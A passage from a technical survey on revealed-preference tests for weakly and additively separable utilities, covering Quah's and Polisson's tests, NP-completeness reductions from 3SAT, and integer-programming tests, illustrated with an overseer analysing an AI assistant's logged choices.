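| Day 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1.5 | 1, 2 |
| Day 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 1.5, 1 | 2, 1 |

On each day, the other day's group bundle costs 1 credit more than the chosen one, and the other day's outside bundle costs half a credit less. Neither day's choice is revealed preferred to the other's, either within the group or overall, so the data pass the first two steps. For the third, setting S₁ = S₂ and δ₁ = δ₂ = 1 satisfies the group's inequalities and makes the two group bundles equally good. On each day, the other day's purchase then counts as half a credit cheaper than the chosen one, which creates a cycle, so these numbers fail the third step. Keeping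 both δ's at 1 but making S₂ larger than S₁ by 1 also satisfies the group's inequalities. On day 1, day 2's purchase then counts as half a credit more expensive than the chosen one, so there is no cycle and the data are weakly separable.

In 2003, Fleissig and Whitney proposed a better way to guess the numbers. As Cherchye and colleagues explain, it uses a linear program and superlative index numbers, which are formulas statisticians use to combine many goods into one quantity and one price. A common choice is the Fisher index, which compares two bundles by taking the ratio of their costs at the first day's prices and the same ratio at the second day's prices, then taking the square root of their product. For checks and test runs in the first example, both ratios are 4/3, so the index is also 4/3. Setting S₁ = 3 and S₂ = 4, with a price of 1 on both days, satisfies the group's inequalities,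 and the data pass the last step immediately.

The repair still isn't an exact test. In Quah's example the ratios are 2 and 1/2, so the Fisher index treats the two group bundles as equal, which is the guess that failed. An index number depends only on data from inside the group, but the S's that work may also depend on what the agent bought outside it.

Fleissig and Whitney's test does well on simulated data. Jones, McCloud and Edgerton (2007), in *Nonparametric tests of the necessary and sufficient conditions for separability*, generated purchases from a utility with known groups. Both that test and Jones and Stracca's test for additive separability identified the separable structure in nearly all cases. Hjertstrand, in *A Monte Carlo Study of the Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Weak Separability*, also found little bias in Fleissig and Whitney's test, though it seemed sensitive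 to measurement error.

In 1994, Swofford and Whitney instead tried to solve for all the unknowns at once. Their method is exact in principle, but Cherchye and colleagues note that 60 observations already require at least 3,540 linear and 3,540 nonlinear constraints, and that the usual algorithms can stop at a solution that is only locally best. A researcher may then reject separability even though a suitable utility exists. Hjertstrand found that this method outperformed all the step-by-step procedures but still had some bias, most likely because it is so complex to run.

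An overseer who stops after the first two steps and treats the data as separable risks the opposite error, because GARP gets easier to satisfy as the number of goods grows. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give a two-budget example in which about 82 percent of possible choices satisfy GARP with two goods and about 95 percent with three. They prove that, with a fixed number of observations and enough variation in prices, the share approaches 100 percent exponentially fast. So almost any behaviour would satisfy GARP in a log with dozens of goods.

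### Quah's test for weak separability

All these procedures use Varian's assumption that U and s are concave. By Afriat's theorem, this assumption makes no difference when testing whether choices fit some utility function, but Quah showed that it does when the function must be weakly separable.

His counterexample has one outside good, which always costs 1 credit, and a group of two goods. At group prices (1, 2), with 15 credits to spend, the agent is seen to choose each of these on different occasions:

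- 12 of the outside good with group bundle (1, 1);
- 3 of the outside good with group bundle (4, 4);
- 11 of the outside good with group bundle (4, 0).

The agent made all three choices from the same budget, so they must be equally good. If the utility is concave, any mixture of the first two is at least as good as they are, and therefore at least as good as the third. One such mixture contains 11 of the outside good and 4/3 of each good in the group. On another occasion, at group prices (2, 1), the agent spends 8 credits on the group and buys (4, 0), when 4/3 of each good would have cost only 4. Under weak separability, (4, 0) is then the better group bundle whatever accompanies it, so the mixture must be worse than the third choice, which is a contradiction. The full example has six observations, and Quah proves that a weakly separable utility rationalizes them, but no concave weakly separable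 utility does. These data would fail Varian's conditions.

Quah (2013), in *A revealed preference test for weakly separable preferences*, gives a test that does not require U to be concave. The test combines every group bundle that occurs in the data with every outside bundle that occurs. In the two-day example this gives four combinations, two of which the agent never bought. Quah proved that a weakly separable utility rationalizes the data exactly when some ranking of these combinations agrees with the observed choices and ranks the group bundles the same way whichever outside bundle accompanies them. There are only finitely many rankings, so in principle checking them all always settles the question.

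The later version of his paper organizes the search around the group:

1. Choose a ranking of the observed group bundles that agrees with the preferences revealed inside the group.
2. Use it to draw extra conclusions from each purchase. If the agent could have afforded the outside bundle of some other purchase together with a group bundle ranked at least as high as that purchase's own, then what it actually bought is revealed preferred to that other purchase.
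3. Check these enlarged comparisons for cycles that contain a strict preference. If there are none, the data fit a weakly separable utility. If there is one, go back and try another ranking.

On each day in the two-day example, the agent could have kept that day's group bundle and bought the other day's outside bundle for a total of 4.5 of its 5 credits. If the two group bundles tie, each day's purchase is therefore strictly preferred to the other's, which is a cycle. If day 2's group bundle ranks higher, it no longer follows that day 1's purchase is preferred to day 2's, because the alternative available on day 1 had a worse group bundle than day 2's purchase. Only the preference for day 2's purchase over day 1's remains, so the data pass.

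Skipping the first step and using only the preferences that the group's data reveal would be much quicker, but it can give the wrong answer. Quah shows this with four observations. The agent chooses between group bundles A and B, and the one it rejects always costs twice as much as the one it buys, so the group's data don't reveal which it prefers. On day 1 it buys A with an outside bundle z₁ when it could have had B with z₂ for less. On day 2 it buys B with z₂ when it could have had B with z₁ for less. A with z₁ is therefore preferred to B with z₂, which is preferred to B with z₁, so under weak separability A must rank above B. Days 3 and 4 repeat the pattern with different outside goods and with A and B exchanged, so B must rank above A. No weakly separable utility fits all four days, although one could fit either pair alone and the data satisfy GARP both overall and within the group.

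Checking one ranking is quick, but ten group bundles with no revealed preferences among them have more than 3.6 million strict rankings, and twenty have more than 10¹⁸. Quah considers the test feasible when the data set is small or has few separable groups, and notes that economists often work with fewer than 15 observations. Echenique (2014), in *Testing for separability is hard*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, so a fast test that works on all data should not be expected.

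### Polisson's test for additivity

Assuming concavity can also make the test for additive separability reject data that an additive utility fits. Suppose the assistant buys only searches and checks, at the same prices as before. It buys 1 search and 3 checks on day 1, then 3 searches and 2 checks on day 2. The linear program again requires 2λ₂ ≤ λ₁ from searches and λ₁ ≤ λ₂ from checks, so it rejects the data. But a non-concave additive utility can fit them if the second search is worth almost nothing without a third. An assistant might well value searches this way if it needs three sources to confirm a fact.

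*A lattice test for additive separability* (Polisson, 2018) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for choices to fit an additively separable utility, without assuming that the sub-utilities are concave. The lattice contains every bundle that combines, for each good, either zero or a quantity that occurs in the data. The unknowns are the values of each good's quantities, and larger quantities must have higher values. On each day, the chosen bundle's total value must be at least that of every lattice point that costs no more, and strictly greater than that of every point that costs less.

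It is enough to check bundles on the lattice because one can round any affordable bundle down, good by good, to quantities that occur in the data. The rounded bundle is a lattice point and costs no more. If each sub-utility stays flat between the observed quantities, rounding doesn't change the bundle's value, so no affordable bundle can beat the chosen one. Replacing the flat stretches with gently rising ones takes more care and requires the strict inequalities.

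In the two-good example, these values pass:

| Quantity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of searches | 0 | 1 | – | 3 |
| Value of checks | 0 | – | 5 | 6 |

Day 1's bundle is worth 7, and day 2's is worth 8. The assistant could have chosen day 1's bundle again on day 2, but day 2's bundle was not available on day 1.

The three-good data from the start of the section still fail. On day 1 the assistant could have exchanged one check for one search at no extra cost, going from (1, 2, 1) to (2, 1, 1). It didn't, so one search and two checks must be worth at least as much as two searches and one check. On day 2 it could have made the opposite exchange and saved a credit, going from (2, 1, 3) to (1, 2, 3). It didn't, so two searches and one check must be worth strictly more. These two conclusions contradict each other whether or not the sub-utilities are concave.

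Polisson applied the test to the food purchases of British households and found that additive separability explained them rather well. However, *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (2021) notes that each separable part must be one-dimensional, so the test can't assess whether searches form one group and checks and test runs another. The inequalities are linear, but the lattice grows quickly, and eight observations of ten goods can produce 9¹⁰ lattice points, or about 3.5 billion. The small linear program for additivity requires assuming diminishing returns.

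### Choices between pairs of options

Most logs of an AI system's decisions contain no prices or budgets, only the options on offer and the one it picked. For additive separability this makes the test simpler. Suppose the overseer knows the grouping and describes each plan by its level of helpfulness, cost and risk. The unknowns are the values a, b and c of each level that occurs in the log. When the assistant picks plan x over plan y, the log adds one inequality:

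a(x) + b(x) + c(x) ≥ a(y) + b(y) + c(y) + 1.

This applies the definition of an additive utility in *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* only to the pairs in the log. The margin of 1 rules out the trivial solution in which every value is zero, and any positive margin would work. If a menu has more than two plans, each rejected plan adds an inequality.

The result is a linear program that doesn't require assuming concavity. With 10,000 pairwise choices and 20 levels of each attribute, it has 10,000 inequalities and 60 unknowns, which is small for a modern solver. If a group contains several attributes, such as the risk of deletion and the risk of a leak, the overseer treats each combination that occurs in the log as a separate level. This adds unknowns, and the choices constrain them less if most combinations occur only once. An overseer who doesn't know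 the grouping has to repeat the test for each candidate grouping, and there are 115,975 ways to divide ten attributes into groups.

When the program has no solution, one can always find a list of choices, perhaps with some repeated, whose inequalities add up to a contradiction. Suppose the assistant makes these three choices between plans that differ in helpfulness and safety:

| Chosen plan | Rejected plan |
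|---|---|
| Low helpfulness, medium safety | Medium helpfulness, low safety |
| Medium helpfulness, high safety | High helpfulness, medium safety |
| High helpfulness, low safety | Low helpfulness, high safety |

Each level of helpfulness and of safety appears once in each column, so under an additive utility the two columns have the same total value. But the inequalities require the chosen plans to be worth at least 3 more in total. So no additive utility fits these choices, even though no two of them conflict.

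A utility that always rises with both helpfulness and safety can still fit all three, and it is weakly separable in each attribute. Weak separability of a group with several attributes doesn't reduce to a sum of this kind. The overseer has to find one ranking of the group's combinations that is consistent with every choice in the log, as in Quah's test.

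## Why testing for weak separability is NP-complete

Quah's test can involve an astronomical number of rankings, but that doesn't prove the problem is hard, because a better method might need to check only a few of them. *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability* (He and Hu, 2026) gives a shortcut of this kind for a different revealed preference test. A person answers the same m survey questions in n rounds, with a different constraint on the answers each time. The test checks whether all the person's answers fit a utility that peaks at one ideal set of answers. The ideal could lie on either side of each round's constraint, which gives 2ⁿ conceivable patterns, but the paper proves that at most 2(m + 1)n of them need to be checked. With 5 questions and 20 rounds, that means 240 patterns instead of about a million.

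One can turn any 3SAT formula, in polynomial time, into a list of choices that fits a weakly separable utility exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. A polynomial-time test for weak separability would therefore also solve 3SAT in polynomial time, which would prove that P = NP. The published proofs use prices and budgets, which make this idea hard to see, so this section starts with choices between two options.

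### A reduction with choices between two options

Suppose each plan in the overseer's log has a risk profile z and other features o, such as its cost and the kind of job. The overseer wants to know whether the log fits a utility U(s(z), o) that rises with s. Under such a utility, the assistant ranks risk profiles the same way whatever the other features are. Each pick counts as a strict preference.

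Given any 3SAT formula, we create two risk profiles, pᵢ and qᵢ, for each variable xᵢ. (In this section p and q are not prices.) We treat xᵢ as true if the assistant ranks pᵢ above qᵢ, and as false if it doesn't. Every ranking of the risk profiles then assigns true or false to each variable.

Each clause becomes three choices. For the clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", create three sets of other features, a, b and c, that occur nowhere else in the log. The assistant chooses as follows:

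| Chosen plan | Rejected plan |
|---|---|
| p₁ with a | q₂ with b |
| p₂ with b | q₃ with c |
| p₃ with c | q₁ with a |

Suppose all three variables are false, so that the assistant ranks each q above the corresponding p. Under weak separability it does so whatever the other features are, so it prefers q₁ with a to p₁ with a, and likewise for the other two pairs. Writing ≻ for "is better than" and combining these preferences with the choices gives

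(q₁, a) ≻ (p₁, a) ≻ (q₂, b) ≻ (p₂, b) ≻ (q₃, c) ≻ (p₃, c) ≻ (q₁, a).

This is a cycle, so no utility with that ranking of the risk profiles fits the choices.

If at least one of the variables is true, there is no cycle. For example, suppose x₁ is true and the other two are false. Then the values 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for (p₁, a), (q₂, b), (p₂, b), (q₃, c), (p₃, c) and (q₁, a) fit all three choices and the ranking. More generally, the choices lead from a to b, from b to c and from c back to a, so any cycle has to use all three. It must also get from q₁ to p₁ at a, from q₂ to p₂ at b and from q₃ to p₃ at c. If any variable in the clause is true, one of those steps is missing. (A tie between a p and its q would also let the cycle through, so ties never help.)

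For a negated literal, exchange p and q. The clause "x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃" gives these choices:

- p₁ with a over p₂ with b;
- q₂ with b over q₃ with c;
- p₃ with c over q₁ with a.

They create a cycle only when x₁ is false, x₂ is true and x₃ is false, which is the one combination that makes the clause false.

If x₁ occurs in twenty clauses, then p₁ and q₁ occur with twenty different sets of other features, and weak separability requires the assistant to rank them the same way every time. So x₁ has the same truth value in every clause. Since each clause has its own a, b and c, no cycle can run from one clause into another. The log therefore fits a weakly separable utility exactly when some truth assignment satisfies every clause. The conversion is also quick, and turns a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses into 1,200 choices involving 200 risk profiles.

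Each plan in this log occurs in only one choice, so without the requirement of separability the choices could never conflict, and some utility would fit them whatever the formula. The difficulty comes entirely from having to find a single ranking of the risk profiles that is consistent with all the choices.

The problem is also in NP, with a ranking of the risk profiles as the certificate. To check a ranking, we pair every risk profile in the log with every set of other features in the log and draw a dot for each pair. We draw an arrow from each chosen plan to the plan it beat, and from better risk profiles to worse ones among dots with the same other features. If the arrows contain a loop, the ranking fails. Otherwise, we can number the dots so that every arrow points to a lower number, and these numbers are a weakly separable utility that fits the log. The number of dots is at most the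 square of the number of plans, so the check takes polynomial time.

The problem is NP-complete even with two attributes, z and o, as long as both can take many values and nothing fixes the order of those values beforehand.

### Many attributes with two values each

Lang and Mengin, in *The Complexity of Learning Separable ceteris paribus Preferences*, studied a closely related problem. Their options have many attributes, and in the main case each attribute has two possible values. They ask whether one value of each attribute can be better than the other regardless of the remaining attributes. In their example, a traveller chooses

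- a KLM night flight to Heathrow over an Aeroflot day flight to Gatwick;
- an Aeroflot night flight to Heathrow over a KLM day flight to Heathrow;
- a KLM day flight to Heathrow over a KLM night flight to Heathrow.

The traveller chose the day flight over the night flight when both were KLM flights to Heathrow, so the traveller prefers day flights. Choosing Aeroflot at night over KLM by day must then reflect a preference for Aeroflot. Choosing a KLM night flight to Heathrow over an Aeroflot day flight to Gatwick can only reflect a preference for Heathrow. If the traveller later chooses an Aeroflot night flight to Gatwick over an Aeroflot day flight to Gatwick, no separable preference fits all four choices.

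Each of these choices works like a clause, because the chosen option must be better on at least one of the attributes on which the two options differ. Otherwise, the rejected option would be better on all of them. If the options differ on three attributes, the choice corresponds to a clause with three literals, so a 3SAT formula needs only one choice per clause rather than three.

This doesn't yet prove that the whole set of choices is hard to rationalize, because choices that make sense individually can still form a cycle. Lang and Mengin call a data set "weakly separable" if some ranking of each attribute's values is compatible with every choice taken by itself. Economists use the term differently, and a data set can pass this test even if it contains the same choice made both ways. A data set is "strongly separable" if a single overall ranking also agrees with all the choices together,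 which is what rationalizing them means. Testing for either property is NP-complete. To show that strong separability is hard to test too, Lang and Mengin add one new attribute for every choice. In the fifth choice, both options have the fifth new attribute set one way and all the other new attributes set the opposite way. This gives each choice its own background, much as a, b and c do in the reduction above, so the choices can't combine into an unwanted cycle.

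They also found some easy cases. If the options in each choice differ on at most two attributes, checking the choices individually takes polynomial time, because the clauses have at most two literals. This result depends on the preferences being separable. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) describes an earlier result on networks in which the ranking of one attribute's values may depend on two other attributes. Checking whether such a network agrees with a set of comparisons is NP-hard even when the options differ on at most two attributes.

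Testing is also easy if the chosen option must be better on every attribute where the options differ. Each choice then shows how the traveller ranks the values of those attributes, and the test only has to check whether these rankings conflict. Lang and Mengin consider this requirement much too strong. Someone may want both to get rich and to have good weather tomorrow, and if they have to pick one, their choice will be worse on the other.

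Lang and Mengin's proof uses a growing number of attributes with two values each, while the reduction with risk profiles uses two attributes with a growing number of values. So limiting only the number of attributes, or only the number of values per attribute, does not make the problem easy. Limiting both does, because there are then only a fixed number of possible options, and one can try every ranking of them. The two problems differ slightly, since Lang and Mengin require every attribute to be separable from the rest and the risk-profile version requires this only of z.

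### What prices and budgets add

In shopping data, each purchase reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over every other bundle the agent could have afforded, so a reduction has to avoid creating unintended comparisons. More of every good is also better, so a bundle that contains more of everything than another must rank above it. And with few goods, some patterns of revealed preference can't arise.

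Echenique overcame these problems with only nine goods, two in the group and seven outside it. Each clause of the formula becomes six purchases. He thinks it is important to fix the number of goods because most economic studies use only a handful. Deaton's classic 1974 study of British spending also used nine.

The risk-profile reduction is a simplification of the nine-good construction, and both use the same kind of cycle. For each variable xᵢ, the bundle qᵢ contains i units of the first good in the group and 1/i of the second, and pᵢ contains i + ½ units of the first and 1/(i + ½) of the second. The two quantities in each bundle multiply to 1, so the bundles all lie on a hyperbola and none has more of both goods than another.

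Revealed preference within the group must not settle the ranking either. Echenique therefore sets the group prices for each bundle so that the budget line just touches the hyperbola there. At the prices for (t, 1/t), the bundle (r, 1/r) costs

(r/t + t/r) / 2

credits. This is 1 when r = t and more than 1 otherwise. For example, q₁ is (1, 1) and p₁ is about (1.5, 0.67). Each costs 1 credit at its own prices and about 1.08 at the other's. An agent that buys one of them with 1 credit reveals nothing about how it ranks the other, so every ranking of these bundles remains possible.

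The goods outside the group replace a, b and c. A purchase of p₁ with a is supposed to reveal a preference over q₂ with b. But if the agent could have afforded q₂ with b, it could probably also have afforded p₂ with b, which differs only within the group. This would reveal that p₁ with a is better than p₂ with b. If the same happened with the other two choices, p₂ with b would be better than p₃ with c, and p₃ with c would be better than p₁ with a. The data would then contain a cycle regardless of the formula.

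Echenique solves this by inserting an extra purchase into each comparison. In the table, a to f each stand for one unit of a different good outside the group, and q⁺ is q plus a tiny amount of both group goods.

| Purchase | Revealed preferred to |
|---|---|
| p₁ with a | q₂⁺ with d |
| q₂⁺ with d | q₂ with b |
| p₂ with b | q₃⁺ with e |
| q₃⁺ with e | q₃ with c |
| p₃ with c | q₁⁺ with f |
| q₁⁺ with f | q₁ with a |

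When the agent buys p₁ with a, the good a is expensive, d costs almost nothing, and b, c, e and f are unaffordable. If the agent buys a, it has 1 credit left for the group, which is enough for p₁ but not for any other bundle on the hyperbola. Without a, it can afford any of the group bundles together with d, including q₂⁺. When it buys q₂⁺ with d, both b and d cost almost nothing, and the group prices are those for q₂. It could have afforded q₂ with b, but not p₂ with b. The other purchases work the same way.

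The ninth good prevents a cycle from passing through two clauses. Every bundle includes some of it, and the quantity doubles from each clause to the next. When the agent buys a bundle for one clause, it could always have afforded the bundles for earlier clauses, but never those for later ones. But the group bundles pᵢ and qᵢ are the same in every clause that contains xᵢ, so separability requires the agent to rank them the same way each time, as with the risk profiles.

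### Two corrections to the nine-good proof

The account above corrects two slips in the proof in Echenique's January 2014 text. One is in the definition of true and false. In that text, xᵢ is true when the bundle (i, 1/i) ranks above the bundle at i + ½, which in the notation here means that qᵢ ranks above pᵢ. But the purchases create a cycle when q ranks above p for all three literals, so under that definition a clause would create a cycle when all of its literals are true. The lemma meant to rule out cycles for true clauses reverses the comparisons that a cycle needs. Exchanging true and false in the definition fixes this.

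The other slip in the text concerns the goods outside the group, where the bundles in the roles of b and c each contain everything in a, plus one more good. Since more is better, q₂ with b is better than q₂ with a. And p₁ with a is revealed preferred to q₂ with b, so it must also be better than q₂ with a. Separability then requires p₁ to rank above q₂, which is unintended.

This can make the data fail even when the formula has a solution. Take the two clauses

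(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not-x₂ or not-x₁ or x₃).

Making x₃ true satisfies both clauses. But "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" forces p₁ above q₂, and the other clause, which swaps the p's and q's for its negated literals, forces q₂ above p₁, so no weakly separable utility fits the purchases. Using three unrelated goods for a, b and c, and pricing the unwanted ones too high to buy, fixes this. The construction still needs only nine goods, so the theorem still holds.

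Echenique states that the problem is NP-complete but proves only that it is NP-hard, by a reduction from 3SAT. Membership in NP follows from Quah's theorem about rankings of the combinations of group bundles and outside bundles. With K purchases there are at most K² combinations, so a ranking of them is a short certificate that can be checked quickly against the purchases.

(Echenique's definition is slightly stricter than the usual one, because the purchased bundle must be strictly better than everything else the agent could afford. This makes no difference to the hardness argument, since all the comparisons in the cycle are strict anyway.)

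### The proof for concave utilities

Cherchye and colleagues had already proved a hardness result for Varian's conditions, which apply when both U and s are concave. Their proof reduces from monotone 3SAT, a restricted version of 3SAT that is still NP-complete. In monotone 3SAT, the literals in each clause are either all negated or all unnegated.

The reduction uses six purchases and twelve goods for each clause, with half of the goods in the group. A formula with 100 clauses therefore produces 600 purchases over 1,200 goods. Each literal in each clause has its own two purchases, t and v, and is true if the sub-utility at t is at least as high as at v.

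Because x₁ gets new purchases every time it occurs, something else has to keep its truth values consistent. Suppose one clause contains x₁ and another contains not-x₁. Call their purchases t and v, and t′ and v′. The group prices ensure that v has a strictly higher sub-utility than t′, and that v′ has a strictly higher one than t. If both literals were true, the sub-utilities would satisfy

S(t) ≥ S(v) > S(t′) ≥ S(v′) > S(t),

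which is impossible. So x₁ and not-x₁ can't both be true.

The clause itself again produces a cycle. The prices and quantities make t₁ revealed preferred to v₂, t₂ to v₃, and t₃ to v₁. At the prices for v₁, the outside bundles in t₁ and v₁ cost the same, so the comparison between the two purchases depends only on their sub-utilities. If literal 1 is false, v₁ has the higher sub-utility and is therefore preferred to t₁. The same holds for literals 2 and 3, so if all three are false, the preferences form a cycle:

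t₁ → v₂ → t₂ → v₃ → t₃ → v₁ → t₁.

To prove the other direction, Cherchye and colleagues start from a satisfying assignment and construct numbers that meet Varian's conditions. They need only four levels of sub-utility, 1 to 4, however long the formula is. By Varian's theorem, a concave weakly separable utility then fits the purchases.

### NP-complete and NP-hard

The November 2012 working paper by Cherchye and colleagues calls the problem NP-complete, while the abstract of their 2015 article in the *Journal of Econometrics* calls it NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, whether or not it belongs to NP. Some NP-hard problems lie outside NP and may be much harder than 3SAT. The article's claim is therefore weaker than the working paper's but consistent with it.

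The reduction from monotone 3SAT proves only that the problem is NP-hard, although the working paper introduces it as a proof that the problem belongs to NP. Membership in NP follows from another result in the same paper, which rewrites Varian's conditions as linear constraints with yes-or-no variables. Each variable records, for one ordered pair of purchases, whether the utility at the first is at least as high as at the second. Given these answers, a linear program can check everything else. The answers form a certificate whose length is the square of the number of purchases (360,000 answers for 600 purchases), which is polynomial in the size of the data. The problem is therefore NP-complete, as the working paper states.

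Unless P = NP, weak separability has no counterpart to GARP, meaning a condition that can be checked in polynomial time and holds exactly when the data can be rationalized by a weakly separable utility function. Checking such a condition would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (2025) makes the same argument about a different problem, deciding whether observed exchanges of houses fit a certain notion of stability, which is NP-complete. The argument needs only NP-hardness, so it applies to weak separability under either description.

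### Which problems the proofs cover

The four reductions apply to different data and different kinds of utility:

| Reduction | Data | Utility | What can stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk profiles | Choices between two options | Weakly separable in one attribute | Two attributes |
| Lang and Mengin | Choices between two options | Separable in every attribute | Two values per attribute |
| Echenique | Purchases at known prices | Rising and weakly separable in one group | Nine goods |
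| Cherchye and colleagues | Purchases at known prices | Concave, rising and weakly separable in one group | Neither goods nor purchases |

In all of them the observer already knows how the goods or attributes divide into groups, so the hardness doesn't come from searching for the right grouping. The two theorems about purchases are not interchangeable, because Quah's six-observation example fits a weakly separable utility but not one that is also concave. Echenique's theorem doesn't cover tests that require concavity, and Cherchye and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that such tests remain hard when the number of goods is small.

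Both theorems are about weak separability, not additive separability. He and Hu cite them for the hardness of "separable rationalization", which could suggest that they cover both properties. Crawford and Tian treat the two properties differently when they calculate what share of possible choices would pass each test. With 24 goods in three groups of eight, the share is 66 percent for additive separability. For weak separability, no polynomial-time test is known, so they use only necessary conditions, which give an upper bound of 73 percent.

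The risk-profile reduction shows why the hardness proof doesn't carry over. Suppose the utility has to be a sum, f(z) + g(o). The choices for "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" then require

f(p₁) + g(a) > f(q₂) + g(b)

f(p₂) + g(b) > f(q₃) + g(c)

f(p₃) + g(c) > f(q₁) + g(a).

Adding these inequalities cancels every g. Writing dᵢ for f(pᵢ) − f(qᵢ), what remains is

d₁ + d₂ + d₃ > 0.

Conversely, if this sum is positive, some values of g(a), g(b) and g(c) satisfy all three inequalities. Under weak separability, the same choices require only that at least one of the d's be positive. 3SAT is hard because an algorithm has to find a literal to make true in each clause, and a wrong guess in one clause can make another clause harder to satisfy. With an additive utility, each clause becomes one linear inequality, so a linear program can solve them all together without guessing.

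It is also possible for the formula to be satisfiable when no additive utility fits the choices. For example, making x₁ true and x₂ false satisfies both "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "not-x₁ or not-x₂ or not-x₃", so a weakly separable utility fits the six choices. But no additive utility fits them, because d₁ + d₂ + d₃ would have to be both positive and negative.

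## What the hardness result rules out, and how the tests run in practice

Unless P = NP, no algorithm can test every data set for weak separability correctly and always finish in polynomial time. This worst-case hardness still allows a test that is always correct and usually fast, or a polynomial-time test that occasionally gives the wrong answer.

Cherchye and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rule out efficient tests for particular kinds of data. Quick tests settle many data sets. If the choices violate GARP, no weakly separable utility fits. If they pass the linear program for additive separability, a weakly separable utility does fit, because every additive utility is weakly separable. Only data that quick tests like these leave undecided can be hard. The reductions prove that some such data are hard, but they use purchases that encode logical formulas, and nothing suggests that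 households or AI assistants choose in those patterns.

The theorems also concern how running time grows as the data grow without limit. Eight group bundles have only 40,320 strict rankings, which a computer can check in moments.

If a weakly separable utility fits the choices, a ranking proves it, and anyone can check the ranking quickly. If none fits, there may be no short proof, because if there always were one, NP would equal the class coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. For additive separability, however, a failed test always produces a list of choices that contradict each other.

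### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness doesn't determine how slow the worst cases have to be. For example, a running time of n^(log₂ n) is not polynomial, but at n = 100 it is about 2 × 10¹³ steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for 2ⁿ.

A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, raises the lower bound from "not polynomial" to "exponential". The hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, is that for some positive constant c, every algorithm for 3SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. Echenique's construction uses six purchases per clause, and one can assume that the hardest formulas have a number of clauses proportional to n. If the hypothesis holds, an exact test for weak separability must therefore sometimes take time exponential in the number of purchases.

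In October 2026, two AI companies refuted the hypothesis. OpenAI announced an algorithm for 3SAT on 26 October. In a post on the blog Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives its running time as a polynomial multiplied by 2 to the power of roughly

n · log log n / √(log n).

The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents another such algorithm. An internal Claude model found the core of that algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both results have computer-checked proofs.

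The theorems about weak separability still stand because they don't assume the hypothesis, and the new running time is still far above any polynomial. But the argument that the test must sometimes take exponential time relied on the hypothesis, so it no longer holds. Its conclusion may still be true, since, as Fortnow notes in the Computational Complexity post, a false hypothesis can have true consequences.

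The faster 3SAT algorithm doesn't give an equally fast test for separability either. The reductions turn formulas into choice data, but using the algorithm to test separability requires translating choice data into a formula. Such translations exist because the problem is in NP, but they can add a great many variables.

Suppose the overseer's log contains 100 risk profiles. A natural translation has one true-or-false variable for each pair of profiles, recording which ranks higher, and a clause to forbid each possible cycle among three profiles. This takes 4,950 variables before encoding any of the assistant's choices. But 100 profiles have only about 2⁵²⁵ strict rankings, so trying every ranking takes fewer steps than an algorithm whose exponent is near 4,950. With K profiles, the formula has about K²/2 variables, and the new algorithm reduces that exponent only by a factor that shrinks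 very slowly. Trying every ranking has a much smaller exponent, about K log₂ K. A more compact translation might do better, if someone can find one. Fortnow makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem, for which the best known algorithm still takes about 2ⁿ steps.

The new algorithm makes no difference, even to 3SAT, on data of any realistic size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

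P ≠ NP has better support than the assumptions that have already fallen. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the same blog, Computational Complexity, supports it by noting that a polynomial-time algorithm for 3SAT would yield one for every problem in NP. No comparable theorem supports narrower conjectures about the running times of particular problems. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Researchers have considered it a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). P ≠ NP remains unproved.

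That month, OpenAI released a "strongly polynomial" algorithm for linear programming, as Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. This gave the additive test a stronger guarantee, because the algorithm's number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the prices and quantities have.

### An exact test by integer programming

Cherchye and colleagues responded to their hardness result with a test that is always correct but isn't guaranteed to run quickly. It uses a mixed integer program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1.

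Varian's conditions are hard to check because they multiply unknowns by each other. To avoid this, the test gives each purchase t a utility number uₜ, and uses these numbers only to compare purchases. If purchase v is at least as good as purchase t, then v can't have been cheaper than t at t's prices, because the agent would have bought v and had credits left over. With the group replaced by a single good of quantity S and price 1/δ, this means

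pₜ·xₜ + Sₜ/δₜ ≤ pₜ·xᵥ + Sᵥ/δₜ whenever uᵥ ≥ uₜ.

Multiplying by δₜ gives

δₜ pₜ·xₜ + Sₜ ≤ δₜ pₜ·xᵥ + Sᵥ,

which is linear, because the prices and quantities are known. If v is strictly better, the inequality is strict.

The 0-or-1 variables handle the remaining part, the "whenever", by recording how each ordered pair of purchases compares. When an inequality shouldn't apply, its variable adds a very large number to one side, so the inequality holds automatically.

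Quah's two-day example, on which Varian's three-step procedure can fail, shows how this works. On each day, the other day's group bundle cost 1 credit more than the chosen one, and the other day's outside bundle cost half a credit less. Write D for S₂ − S₁. The group's own inequalities require D to lie between −δ₂ and δ₁. The rest depends on how the two purchases compare:

- If day 2's purchase is at least as good as day 1's, then D ≥ δ₁/2.
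- If day 1's purchase is at least as good as day 2's, then D ≤ −δ₂/2.

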